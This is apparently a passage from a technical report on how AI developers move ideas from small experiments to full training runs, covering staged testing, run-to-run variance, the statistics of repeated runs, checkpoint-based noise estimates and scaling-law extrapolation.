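At the projected capacity of the Wisconsin site, 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 15 hours. These figures measure throughput. To finish in 32 hours, a single GPT-4-scale run would have to go about 70 times as fast as the original, and whether it could depends on the limits just described. Running 23 of them side by side, each for a month, is much easier. That may be good enough for research, since a company could then compare 23 versions of a recipe at a scale it could try only once in 2022.

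Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), where a commenter, Vladimir Nesov, points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Sam McCandlish, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law study with Kaplan, said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation Claude models need, and credited much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports.

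Kaplan's statement doesn't include the number of chips, so it doesn't give the length of any run. At the speed per chip in the earlier worked example, 10²⁶ FLOP takes three months on about 32,000 H100s, or one month on about 96,000. Still, the statement makes very long runs look unlikely for these models. Epoch AI's trend implies that the largest runs would reach about seven and a half months by the end of 2026. A 10²⁶ FLOP run of that length would need fewer than 13,000 H100s, less than a third of the low estimate for GPT-4.5. Anthropic could have trained that slowly but would have had little reason to.

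A new frontier model also does not always need a new pretraining run. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index and GPT-4.5 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. The companies tested their models under different settings, so small differences mean little. But gains of this size from reinforcement learning suggest that a developer can test some ideas at the frontier by training an existing model for a few more weeks, as the Olmo team did, without repeating months of pretraining.

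## How laboratories move an idea from small tests to a full training run

Before putting an idea into a training run that lasts months, developers usually test it in stages, each larger and slower than the last, and drop it if it stops helping.

Several teams have documented these stages in detail. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) covers SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) covers a model with about a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are *active* (used for any one token). Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, publishes its plans, failures and training curves. Its largest model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. The table combines examples from these teams and Olmo 3.

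| Stage | Example | Main measurement | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick test | SmolLM3: 1 billion parameters, 45 billion tokens | Loss and simple benchmarks | 37 hours on 8 H100s |
| Repeats at larger sizes | Microsoft: 0.4 to 2.6 billion active parameters | Computation saved at each size | 7 hours on 8 chips to 22 hours on 128 (calculated) |
| Combined test | Olmo 3: 7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Benchmark scores of the whole recipe | 28 hours on 128 H100s (calculated) |
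| Rehearsal | Marin: 129 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Stability, and loss against a prediction | About a month |
| Final run | Marin: 535 billion parameters, 18 trillion tokens | The same | About 80 days |

### Small tests and repeats at larger sizes

In the quick test, the researcher changes only one thing, so any difference has a single possible cause. Hugging Face looked at benchmark scores as well as loss, because loss can be misleading. For example, Wikipedia is easier to predict than ordinary web pages, so a model trained on it has a lower loss without being more capable. But small models often do no better than guessing on benchmarks. *Olmo 3* therefore measured how much probability a small model gives to the correct answer, which can rise long before the model starts choosing that answer.

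An idea fails a small test if it lowers scores by more than chance would explain. Hugging Face started with code as 25% of SmolLM3's training data, as published research recommended, but scores on English benchmarks fell and the team cut the share to 10%. Its general rule is that researchers can confidently reject a change that hurts at small scale, but a change that helps needs a longer test. This rule seems too strict for ideas that need a long run to take effect, such as the long-memory optimisers that the Yale students tried.

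Researchers then repeat the comparison at several model sizes because, as Microsoft AI reports, the benefit of a new technique or data set often shrinks as computation grows. Microsoft AI uses a *scaling ladder* of models with 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters. Within one experiment, every model trains on the same number of tokens per active parameter, so a model seven times as large needs about 50 times the computation.

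To compare results across sizes, Microsoft AI converts losses into an *efficiency gain*. It first fits a curve to the models trained with the existing recipe:

loss = A × computation^(−α) + E

E is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used. A sets the size of the removable part, and α sets how fast it falls. Solving the curve's equation for computation gives the amount the existing recipe would need to match the new recipe's loss. The efficiency gain is that amount divided by the computation the new recipe used, so a gain of 1.3 means the existing recipe would need 30% more. If an idea had a gain of 1.30 on the smallest model, 1.15 on the next and 1.05 on the third, the developer would have little reason to expect any benefit in the final run.

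An idea can also fail because it is slow. One design that Microsoft AI tested had a gain of 1.03 measured in computation but only 0.82 measured in training time, meaning that the existing design would have reached the same loss in 82% of the time, so Microsoft AI kept the existing design. It still usually compares designs by computation rather than training time, because engineers have had longer to speed up established designs and a new one may become faster with similar work.

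A ladder of small training runs can reveal faults as well as compare ideas. Marin's ladder had four models, from 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, and used about 1% of the final run's computation, according to the Chinese technology outlet 虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). The team noticed abnormal gradients in these runs and added a penalty on very large output scores to keep training from diverging.

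### Combined tests and rehearsals

Changes that help separately may not help together, for instance because they fix the same weakness. Hugging Face and Microsoft AI add each accepted change to the baseline, so later ideas must improve on a recipe that already includes the earlier ones. *Olmo 3* tested single data sources in runs of 5 to 10 billion tokens, then combined the promising ones in five rounds of 100-billion-token tests. These larger tests also checked how well the resulting model responded to post-training.

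With enough small runs, researchers can study combinations directly. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin sorted its text into 200 groups by topic and quality. The team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and fitted a regression that estimates benchmark scores from each group's share of the mixture.

A rehearsal tests whether the whole recipe works at a scale closer to that of the full run. In spring 2026 Marin trained its 129-billion-parameter model with about 10²³ FLOP, or 4% of what the 535-billion-parameter model would take. Before the run began, the team published a loss of 2.252 predicted from a scaling law (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The actual loss was within 1% of the prediction. Sirovatka and colleagues also released their rehearsal models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini,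 which had served as smaller tests of the data, recipe and infrastructure for Trinity Large.

A successful rehearsal makes late changes harder to justify. Dial (2026) explains in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the rehearsal's evidence of stability would not have carried over to a very different design, so such a design needed a larger advantage to be worth the risk. An idea proposed after the rehearsal may have to wait for the next model, even if its small-scale results are good.

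Marin's trial runs used Google's TPU chips and its final run used Nvidia's, so the team spent the month before launch running as much as it could on the new hardware. In about one in ten runs, a numerical error caused the parameters of the output layer to collapse roughly once every 10,000 steps. A single 1,000-step test would have had about a 1% chance of catching this, and the final run took 390,000 steps. The team also found a setting that looked fine at the planned learning rate but produced gradient spikes of about 60 times the median when the rate was 20% higher.

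### Faults that appear only in the final run

The SmolLM3 team ran more than 100 experiments before the final training run, but the run still slowed sharply within hours. This was partly because the data-loading program built an index that grew with the planned number of steps, a problem the short earlier tests had not exposed. The team replaced the program and started again. After a trillion tokens, the model was scoring below its predecessor SmolLM2, a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters.

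The cause was a bug in how the software split the model between two chips. Both halves drew their starting parameters from the same random seed, which made them correlated and slowed learning. The 3-billion-parameter tests had the same bug, but it affected both sides of every comparison, so their results had looked reasonable. The team noticed the problem only because it had saved copies of SmolLM2 from the same point in training. It found the bug within a day and restarted the run.

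Hugging Face reports that the main run took 276,480 chip-hours, experiments before and during it took 115,200, and the restart and debugging took 46,080. The experiments, restart and debugging together took 58% as many chip-hours as the main run.

A recipe can also fail late in a run without any bug. Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter model used a recipe that had been stable at 8 billion parameters and in a trial at 70 billion. After about 80,000 steps and 2.7 trillion tokens, the loss began to spike in ways the team could not suppress, according to Marin's retrospective. The 70-billion-parameter trial had evidently not shown that the recipe would stay stable at 32 billion parameters for that long.

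### Ways to get an answer sooner

*Successive halving* saves computation by stopping weak runs early. Suppose a team has 16 ideas and wants to run each through Hugging Face's quick test, which takes about 300 chip-hours. Testing all 16 in full would take 4,800 chip-hours. Instead, the team trains each for an eighth of the full length, keeps the better half, doubles the training length, and repeats.

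| Tokens processed by each surviving run | Runs in progress | Added cost, in full runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 billion | 16 | 16 × 1/8 = 2 |
| 11.25 billion | 8 | 8 × 1/8 = 1 |
| 22.5 billion | 4 | 4 × 1/4 = 1 |
| 45 billion | 2 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 |

The total is 5 full runs, or about 1,500 chip-hours. On two machines with eight chips each, the team would have its answer in about 4 days instead of 12. With 16 such machines, it could run everything at once and would get its answer after 37 hours with or without halving, so halving would save only chip-hours.

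Successive halving can discard a good idea that starts slowly. Suppose, with tokens counted in billions, that the loss under recipe A is 2.70 + 1.2/√tokens and under recipe B is 2.60 + 1.6/√tokens. At the first cut, A has the lower loss, 3.21 compared with 3.28, and its loss is still lower at the second. By 45 billion tokens, B has the lower loss, 2.84 compared with 2.88, but the team may have stopped training it long before then.

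*Learning-curve extrapolation* is meant to avoid this by fitting a curve to the early part of each run and comparing the predicted endpoints. With perfect measurements, B would have the lower predicted loss. But if the team fitted B's curve to three measurements, at 1.4, 2.8 and 5.6 billion tokens, and the last was 0.01 too high, the predicted final loss would be 0.05 too high and A would appear better. Fitting many points makes the prediction less sensitive to such errors. Predictions can also be wrong because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the loss then falls faster than the earlier curve would suggest.

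Another method is to branch from a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of a partly trained model. To test new mathematics data for SmolLM3, Hugging Face took the main run's checkpoint at about 7 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more tokens, 60% of them from the new data set. At the main run's speed, this takes about 1,000 chip-hours, or just over five hours on 192 chips. Training a fresh model to the same point for each data set would have taken about 140 times as many chip-hours.

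To test new data, teams can continue training from a partly trained model. They normally lower the learning rate during this branch so that it ends in roughly the state of a finished model. Because the starting model is already fairly capable, harder benchmarks can show a difference. But the test measures what the data adds late in training, and shows little about the effect of using it from the beginning. Testing changes to the network's structure usually requires a new run from the start.

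Marin made an exception to save its 32-billion-parameter model. From the 80,000-step checkpoint, the team tried rebuilding the optimiser's stored history and then switching to the Muon optimiser, but the loss spikes returned both times. It then added QK-Norm, which rescales the quantities that the attention mechanism compares, and the spikes disappeared. The loss recovered from the change within about 10 billion tokens of training.

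The team later ran the last 1.07 trillion tokens of training twice from one checkpoint. In the first attempt, the data accidentally included test questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, in a format that lowered the model's score on the usual version. In the second, cleaner data and better shuffling raised the score from 54.7% to 69.1%. Repeating only this part used about a sixth as much compute as repeating the whole run would have. It still took time and attention, and *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) describes one researcher keeping the run going all summer.

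### Where research computation goes

SmolLM3's main run took 63% of the computation Hugging Face reported. The share seems to be much smaller at AI companies. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computation in 2024. For two Chinese companies, they estimated 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai over twelve-month periods ending in 2025.

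MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed research computation costs of $141 million and $216 million when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs by converting the estimated FLOP for each released model to chip-hours and assuming a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They assumed 15–35% utilisation for pretraining and less for reinforcement learning, and matched each period's spending to models released a quarter later. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values to get a range. The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate of about $500 million for final runs out of $5 billion.

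The estimates have wide ranges. MiniMax's Hailuo 02 alone could have cost from $5 million to $51 million, and excluding the Hailuo models lowers the company's share to 12.2%. The estimates also measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending. Z.ai's total excludes hardware it owns.

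The other 77–90% of spending covers generating synthetic training data and training models that the companies never released, as well as experiments. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier should need less exploration, because they can copy what works. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. SmolLM3 also fits, since Hugging Face started from a proven recipe, though its accounts cover only pretraining and mid-training.

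### Why whole programmes take a year or more

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on a podcast that GPT-5.5 was the result of a two-year research effort, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. It is unclear which work he was counting. OpenAI released several other major models in those two years, so the figure probably reflects how long some of the ideas took to reach a product, not the time between releases.

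Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, describes Marin's 535-billion-parameter run as the culmination of a year in which the team grew from one full-time member to ten. During that year the team trained a set of models to fit its scaling laws, completed the rehearsal, built a scheduler and a data pipeline, and moved its software from Google's chips to Nvidia's. The final pretraining run, which ended on 5 November 2026, took less than a fifth of the programme's time.

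Much of this work had to happen in order. The team could not rehearse a recipe before choosing it, and could not test the new chips before they arrived. A fixed deadline then limited how long it could keep making improvements. Dial planned about 25 days of preparation, 80 of training and 15 in reserve, and asked every week whether to launch or keep tuning. With 80 days left for training, another week of tuning would have had to make the run about 10% faster to make up for the lost time.

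Programmes can be much shorter when this groundwork already exists. SmolLM3, which built on SmolLM2, took roughly three months. The AI company Poolside started training Laguna XS.2 just after it finished pretraining a larger model, and released XS.2 five weeks later, according to the *laguna m1 xs2 technical report*. Poolside credits lessons from the larger model for this speed, which suggests that much of the time in a long programme goes into software, data and experience that developers can reuse for the next model.

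## Random variation between runs and how many repeats a result needs

A researcher who trains the same recipe twice usually gets two models with slightly different scores. If she compares two recipes with one run each, the gap between their scores is partly due to her change and partly due to luck. Repeating the runs reduces the effect of luck but takes more compute and often more time. Run-to-run variance therefore affects how quickly researchers can tell whether a small improvement is real.

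### Where the variation comes from

Training programs draw random numbers in several places, and a *seed* is the number that determines which ones they draw. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured each source of variation by changing it while holding the others fixed. They did this on five tasks, from classifying images to predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to immune molecules.

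| Source | How they measured it |
|---|---|
| Initial parameters | Train 200 times, changing only the seed for the starting values |
| Data order | Train 200 times, changing only the seed for shuffling |
| Hardware arithmetic | Train 200 times with every seed fixed |
| Choice of training and test examples | Repeatedly redraw the training set at random and test on examples left out of it |
| Hyperparameter search | Repeat the whole search 20 times, with up to 200 trials in each |

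The choice of examples caused the most variance. Initial parameters and data order each caused about the same amount, generally less than half as much as the choice of examples. Hyperparameter search caused roughly as much as initial parameters, although most researchers search once and then ignore this variance. The tasks were small, one with only about 2,500 examples, so the choice of test data should matter much less to a developer who measures loss on millions of tokens.

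Hardware can affect a run's result because chips round numbers, which makes a sum depend slightly on the order of addition, and training can magnify these tiny differences. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, confirmed an earlier finding that changing one bit of the starting parameters can produce as much variation as changing all the seeds, though this depends on the length of training. Fixing the seeds can make a run repeatable on the same machine, but the result is still one sample from the same range of outcomes.

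Varying only one source also makes repeats less informative than they look. Suppose single runs have variance s², and runs that share their other random choices have correlation r. The average of k such runs has variance

s² × [1/k + r × (k − 1)/k]

As k grows, this approaches r × s², so averaging any number of these runs is at most as precise as averaging 1/r independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found that 100 runs differing only in their initial parameters were equivalent to about two independent runs at best. When they varied everything except the hyperparameter search, 100 runs were equivalent to between 2 and 100 independent runs, depending on the task. This took 21 hours of computation, compared with 1,070 hours for repeating the search each time.

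### Variation in training and variation in evaluation

One run can score higher than another because its model is better, or because an equally good model happened to get more test questions right. To separate these causes, Jordan trained small CIFAR-10 image classifiers 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs (passes through the training images), accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points.

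If a model's errors on different images were independent, chance alone would give test scores a standard deviation of 0.145 points. Variances add, so the real differences in quality have a standard deviation of about √(0.149² − 0.145²), or 0.03 points. Jordan also split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so retraining with new seeds to find a high-scoring run would have gained almost nothing.

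A researcher looking for a gain of 0.1 points still has to average several runs of each recipe or use a larger test set, because each measured score includes the 0.15 points of random variation even though the models may be almost equally good.

The models themselves varied much more when training was short. After 4 epochs, the total standard deviation was 0.56 points, and the real standard deviation, from differences between the models themselves, was 0.52. But when Jordan later ran his contest program 10,000 times, with at most 20 epochs per run, the real variance was at most a fifth of the variance on the test set. He concluded that the speed of convergence matters more than the number of epochs.

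The finding that finished models are almost equally good does not hold when training is unstable or the test data is unfamiliar. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a 2018 language model, 1,000 times each on one small task, and the real standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Image classifiers trained on photographs had a real standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 on sketches.

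Pretraining of small language models seems fairly stable. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size often gave different answers to individual questions, but their average accuracy was similar across seeds, except for two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, which had loss spikes and ended up clearly worse. With only ten runs at that size, the true rate of such failures could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

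For models that reason at length before answering, evaluation can be a bigger source of noise. These models choose each token partly at random, so the same model gets different scores on different attempts, and some popular tests have very few questions. AIME, an American school mathematics contest, has 30, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports evaluating nine models 20 times each, with scores varying by 5 to 15 points depending only on the evaluation seed. It calls these figures standard deviations, but the standard deviation of a score based on 30 independent answers cannot exceed 9.1 points, so the largest figures are probably ranges. Either way, many claimed gains of a few points on such tests could easily be luck.

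Averaging several attempts reduces random variation, but noticeable differences can remain. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs on AIME 2025 can differ. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports scores for Qwen3-1.7B averaged over eight attempts per question. On one contest, three evaluation seeds gave 21.7%, 20.4% and 27.1%. Averaged over four contests, the same seeds gave 34.0%, 35.1% and 35.3%.

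Because evaluation is usually cheaper than training, it makes sense to reduce this noise first. Let T be the standard deviation from training, E the standard deviation from one evaluation, n the number of training runs and m the number of evaluations per trained model. The average score has variance

(T² + E²/m) / n

If T is 1 point and E is 4, this is 17/n with one evaluation per model and 3/n with eight. The extra evaluations reduce the number of training runs needed by more than a factor of five. They don't correct for a set of questions that happens to favour one recipe. Correcting for that requires more questions.

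### How many repeats a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher trains a model n times with each of two recipes, and the results of single runs have standard deviation s for either recipe. Each recipe's average result has variance s²/n, so the difference between the averages has variance 2s²/n. The standard deviation of that difference, known as its standard error, is s × √(2/n).

She should accept a difference as real only if luck would rarely produce one as large. At the usual 5% level, the threshold is 1.96 standard errors in either direction. She also wants a good chance of detecting a real difference d, and the usual target is 80%, known as 80% power. The measured difference varies around d, and 80% of the time it comes out higher than 0.84 standard errors below d. For that point to lie on the threshold, d must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

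d = 2.80 × s × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.80² × (s/d)² ≈ 16 × (s/d)²

Detecting a difference half as large therefore requires four times as many repeats. The table shows how this affects turnaround time when one eight-chip machine does all the runs for both recipes.

| True gain, in standard deviations | Repeats per option | Total time, 3-minute contest run | Total time, 10.4-hour overnight run |
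|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 6 minutes | 21 hours |
| 2 | 4 | 24 minutes | 3.5 days |
| 1 | 16 | 1.6 hours | 2 weeks |
| 0.5 | 64 | 6.4 hours | 8 weeks |

With 32 machines, the researcher could do all 32 runs in the third row at once and have her answer after one night. The repeats would then take up machines she could use for other experiments, but they wouldn't delay her answer. Few researchers have that many machines to spare for one question.

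The formula assumes that she already knows s. If she has to estimate it from the same runs, a standard t-test needs about 17 repeats where the formula gives 16, and about 6 where it gives 4. Estimating s from very few runs is also risky, because the required number of repeats depends on the square of s, and with three runs the 95% interval for s extends from about half the estimate to six times it.

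There are two ways to reduce the number of runs. If many earlier runs have already established the baseline's average, only the new recipe contributes noise, and the 16 becomes 8. The Yale students who set a speedrun record gave each promising idea eight runs, which under this assumption is enough to detect a gain of one standard deviation. The second way, which Bouthillier and colleagues recommend, is to use the same seeds for both recipes. If paired runs have correlation r, the number of repeats is multiplied by 1 − r. This may not help much when the change being tested alters training from the first step, since small differences can grow until the paired runs are barely correlated.

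Variation between seeds is still a problem for current models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Accuracy varied more between seeds than between any of the data sets or recipes tested. Detecting the largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 seeds per option, and detecting a 3.2-point effect about 40. By the formula, both seed counts correspond to a standard deviation of about 5 points. However, the model always reasoned in Greek across three seeds, and its average reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. One run could therefore have been enough to determine whether the training changed the reasoning language, but not whether it improved accuracy.

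Reinforcement learning researchers ran into this problem earlier, because an agent's random early choices affect the data it later learns from. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings on a simulated running robot. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages looked like results from different algorithms, with a p-value of 0.0016. That value may be too low, because the test covered whole learning curves and neighbouring points on a curve are not independent. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

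Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested five algorithms on 26 Atari games with 100 runs each, then drew smaller samples from those runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs, but reliable conclusions from the median score across games, the usual summary, needed 50 to 100. One algorithm was probably better than another that had beaten it in published results. Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting a range of plausible scores and replacing the median with the average of the middle half of all scores, which needs fewer runs for the same precision.

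Bouthillier and colleagues estimated how often the common methods of comparison go wrong. They simulated researchers who compare one run of each algorithm and accept an improvement if it is at least as large as a typical published one, about two standard deviations. These researchers accepted about 10% of useless changes and missed about 75% of worthwhile ones. Averaging 50 runs with the same threshold reduced false acceptances to under 5% but missed about 90% of worthwhile changes, because the threshold was too high for such a precise measurement.

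They proposed instead estimating the probability that one run of the new algorithm beats one run of the old one, and counting 75% or more as a meaningful improvement. For normally distributed scores, the 75% threshold corresponds to a gain of about 0.95 standard deviations. They recommended 29 runs per algorithm, more than the formula above suggests, mainly because they wanted 95% power.

### The best of many trials

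The 5% error rate applies to one planned comparison. A researcher who tests 100 changes that do nothing should expect about five to cross the threshold, and about half of those to look like improvements.

The best of the 100 will look even more convincing. Let F(x) be the chance that one useless change appears to help by less than x standard deviations. The chance that all 100 do is F(x)¹⁰⁰, which equals one half at x = 2.46. On average, the best useless change looks 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. The average is 1.5 for the best of 10, 3.2 for the best of 1,000, and 3.9 for the best of 10,000. Many of the roughly 10,000 speedrun experiments by Prime Intellect's agents must have been variations on the same ideas, but automated searches of that size can clearly produce very large flukes.

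Even when some of the changes work, the winner's score overstates its true gain. Suppose the true effects vary with a standard deviation half that of the noise. Measured in noise standard deviations, the observed effects then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25), or 1.12, and the best of 100 shows a gain of about 2.8. On average only 0.25/1.25, or a fifth, of a measured effect is real, so the winner's true gain is about 0.56. The winner is still a much better choice than a change picked at random, but most of its apparent advantage will disappear in a retest.

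Researchers can correct for this by running the best candidates again with fresh seeds and judging them only on the new runs. Suppose a team tries 100 changes once each, then gives the best ten and the baseline 16 new runs each. This takes 276 runs, compared with 1,616 for testing everything 16 times. However, the single-run first stage can easily miss a good change. If the other 99 changes do nothing, a change with a true gain of one standard deviation has about a 39% chance of reaching the top ten, and one with a gain of two has about a 76% chance.

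Running ten retests also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by ten, which raises the threshold to 2.81 standard errors and the number of repeats needed from 16 to 27. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that in contests with hundreds of entrants, the correction becomes so strict that the choice of winner is bound to be somewhat arbitrary.

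Rerunning with fresh seeds doesn't show whether a change helps only on the particular test questions. To check that, the team needs *held-out* questions that it didn't use to choose the finalists. Jordan's comparison of the two halves of the test set worked this way. If the team then uses the held-out questions to choose between finalists, it needs another set for an unbiased score.

Researchers can also select a favorable score within a single run. Agarwal and colleagues found that some papers reported an agent's highest score at any point in training, while others reported its score at the end. The algorithm CURL had appeared to beat an older one, DER, partly because of this difference. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's method, DER scored far higher than CURL's published result.

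### Estimating the noise from one run

Measuring run-to-run variance directly requires many runs, which takes a lot of compute for all but small models. It takes less compute to estimate the variance from the saved checkpoints of a single run, since a model's benchmark scores go up and down between checkpoints even near the end of training.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested whether the noise in a benchmark's scores between the last checkpoints of one run indicates the noise between separate runs. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial parameters and ten with different data orders, which took 23,000 chip-hours. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these models also tended to vary a lot between checkpoints. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise explained 82% of the differences in noise from initial parameters and 86%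 of those from data order. A developer can therefore learn which benchmarks are noisy without any extra training.

Whether noise matters depends on how far apart the competing models are. Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's *signal-to-noise ratio* as

[(highest score − lowest score) / average score] / [standard deviation of last checkpoints / their average]

The ratio's numerator compares different models trained with similar amounts of computation, and its denominator describes the final stretch of one run. For models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, the ratio was about 40 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings. It was 0.9 on MATH 500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, so the gap between the best and worst models was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise. MATH 500's ratio was higher at 7 billion parameters, at 4.5, while HellaSwag's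 fell to 8 at 32 billion parameters, where the scores were closer together.

A higher signal-to-noise ratio makes small experiments more useful. Heineman and colleagues compared models trained on 25 different data sets and calculated *decision accuracy*, the share of data set pairs that small models rank in the same order as larger ones. The signal-to-noise ratio explained 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks, while signal or noise alone explained little. Small models can also be consistently wrong if the better option changes with model size.

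Changing the measurement often raises the ratio without extra training. On MBPP, a programming test, the ratio rose from 2 to 42 when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer, as the *Olmo 3* team did, instead of counting solved problems. Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints of both small and large models raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%.

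Adding questions did not always make a test more reliable. AutoBencher, a test of more than 30,000 questions written by a language model, was noisier than a sample of 300 questions from ARC Easy, a school science test. For MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 16 subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios ranked models more reliably than the full set. Half of the 20 subjects with the most errors in their questions or answers were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

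Checkpoint noise doesn't show whether a whole run has gone badly, as two runs in *PolyPythias* did. All the checkpoints come from the same run, so their scores can be steady and still be too low. In the two poor runs, statistics of the parameters began to look abnormal long before the scores fell, which could in principle serve as a warning. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably, and stopping a run that late would save little training time.

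### What a single frontier run can show

Detecting a gain of one standard deviation between two recipes takes 32 runs. If each took 80 days, as Marin's largest run did, running them one after another on the same cluster would take seven years. Even one repeat would double the cost of the final run and mostly produce a second model much like the first. A developer with that much spare computing power would usually rather train a larger model or do more small experiments.

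With one run per recipe, the sample-size formula gives a detectable gain of four standard deviations, and the developer would have to estimate the standard deviation from smaller models. Runs at different sizes can partly replace repeats. A change that has no effect has a 1 in 32 chance of winning at all five sizes on a scaling ladder. If a large run's loss is close to the predicted value, as it was in Marin's rehearsal, that is also evidence that nothing has gone badly wrong, although it doesn't show that another recipe would have done worse.

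Some questions can be studied with a proper control group inside a single run. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of memorisation. A researcher can randomly include some documents in the training data and leave out similar ones, then compare the model's loss on the two groups. One run can contain thousands of documents, so the averages can be very precise.

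Privacy researchers use a version of this with *canaries*, artificial examples that they add to the training data at random. Suppose there are 1,000 canaries, each with an even chance of inclusion, and an auditor guesses from the model's behaviour which were included. If the model reveals nothing, the auditor should get about 500 right, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16. A score of 560 would be almost four standard deviations above chance, which is strong evidence that the model reveals some of its training data.

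The main weakness of these designs is interference. All the documents train the same parameters, so adding one can change the model's behaviour on others, including those in the control group. König and colleagues think researchers have paid too little attention to this. Canaries can also reduce the model's accuracy, by between a negligible amount and about 5%, depending on the method.

None of this works for the learning rate, the optimiser or the design of the network, because each applies to the whole run and leaves no untreated part for comparison. Branching from a checkpoint can test changes to some of them, but only changes made late in the run. For choices made at the start, the developer has to rely on smaller runs.

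## Predicting a large model's loss and settings from small runs

A developer who can afford only one full-size training run can still train hundreds of small models and extrapolate from their results to estimate the large model's final loss before the run starts. Extrapolation can also suggest settings such as the learning rate, which are too expensive to tune by trial and error at full size.

### How researchers build a scaling law

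A *scaling law* is a formula that relates loss to model size, data or computation, with constants that researchers fit to real runs. The most common one for language models is

loss = floor + A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β

The floor, like E in Microsoft AI's curve, is the loss that would always remain, because no model can predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite text. To find the five constants, researchers train a grid of small models of different sizes on different amounts of text. A program then searches for the constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses.

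DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 used more than 400 models and obtained

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / parameters^0.34 + 410.7 / tokens^0.28

For the overnight run in the earlier worked example, with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the last two terms are 0.354 and 0.536, so the predicted loss is 2.58. With a thousand times the computation, the run could use 31.6 times the parameters and 31.6 times the text. The two terms would then fall to 0.109 and 0.204, and the predicted loss to 2.00.

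Now suppose the researchers overestimate both exponents by 0.02, but their curve still gives the correct loss for the overnight run.

| Extrapolation in computation | True loss | Predicted loss | Computation needed to reach the predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.318 | 2.303 | 1.16 times the budget |
| 100 times | 2.133 | 2.113 | 1.36 times the budget |
| 1,000 times | 2.003 | 1.982 | 1.58 times the budget |

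At a thousandfold extrapolation, the predicted loss is only 1% too low, but the developer would need 58% more computation to reach it. Loss falls so slowly at large scale that a small error in loss corresponds to a large error in computation.

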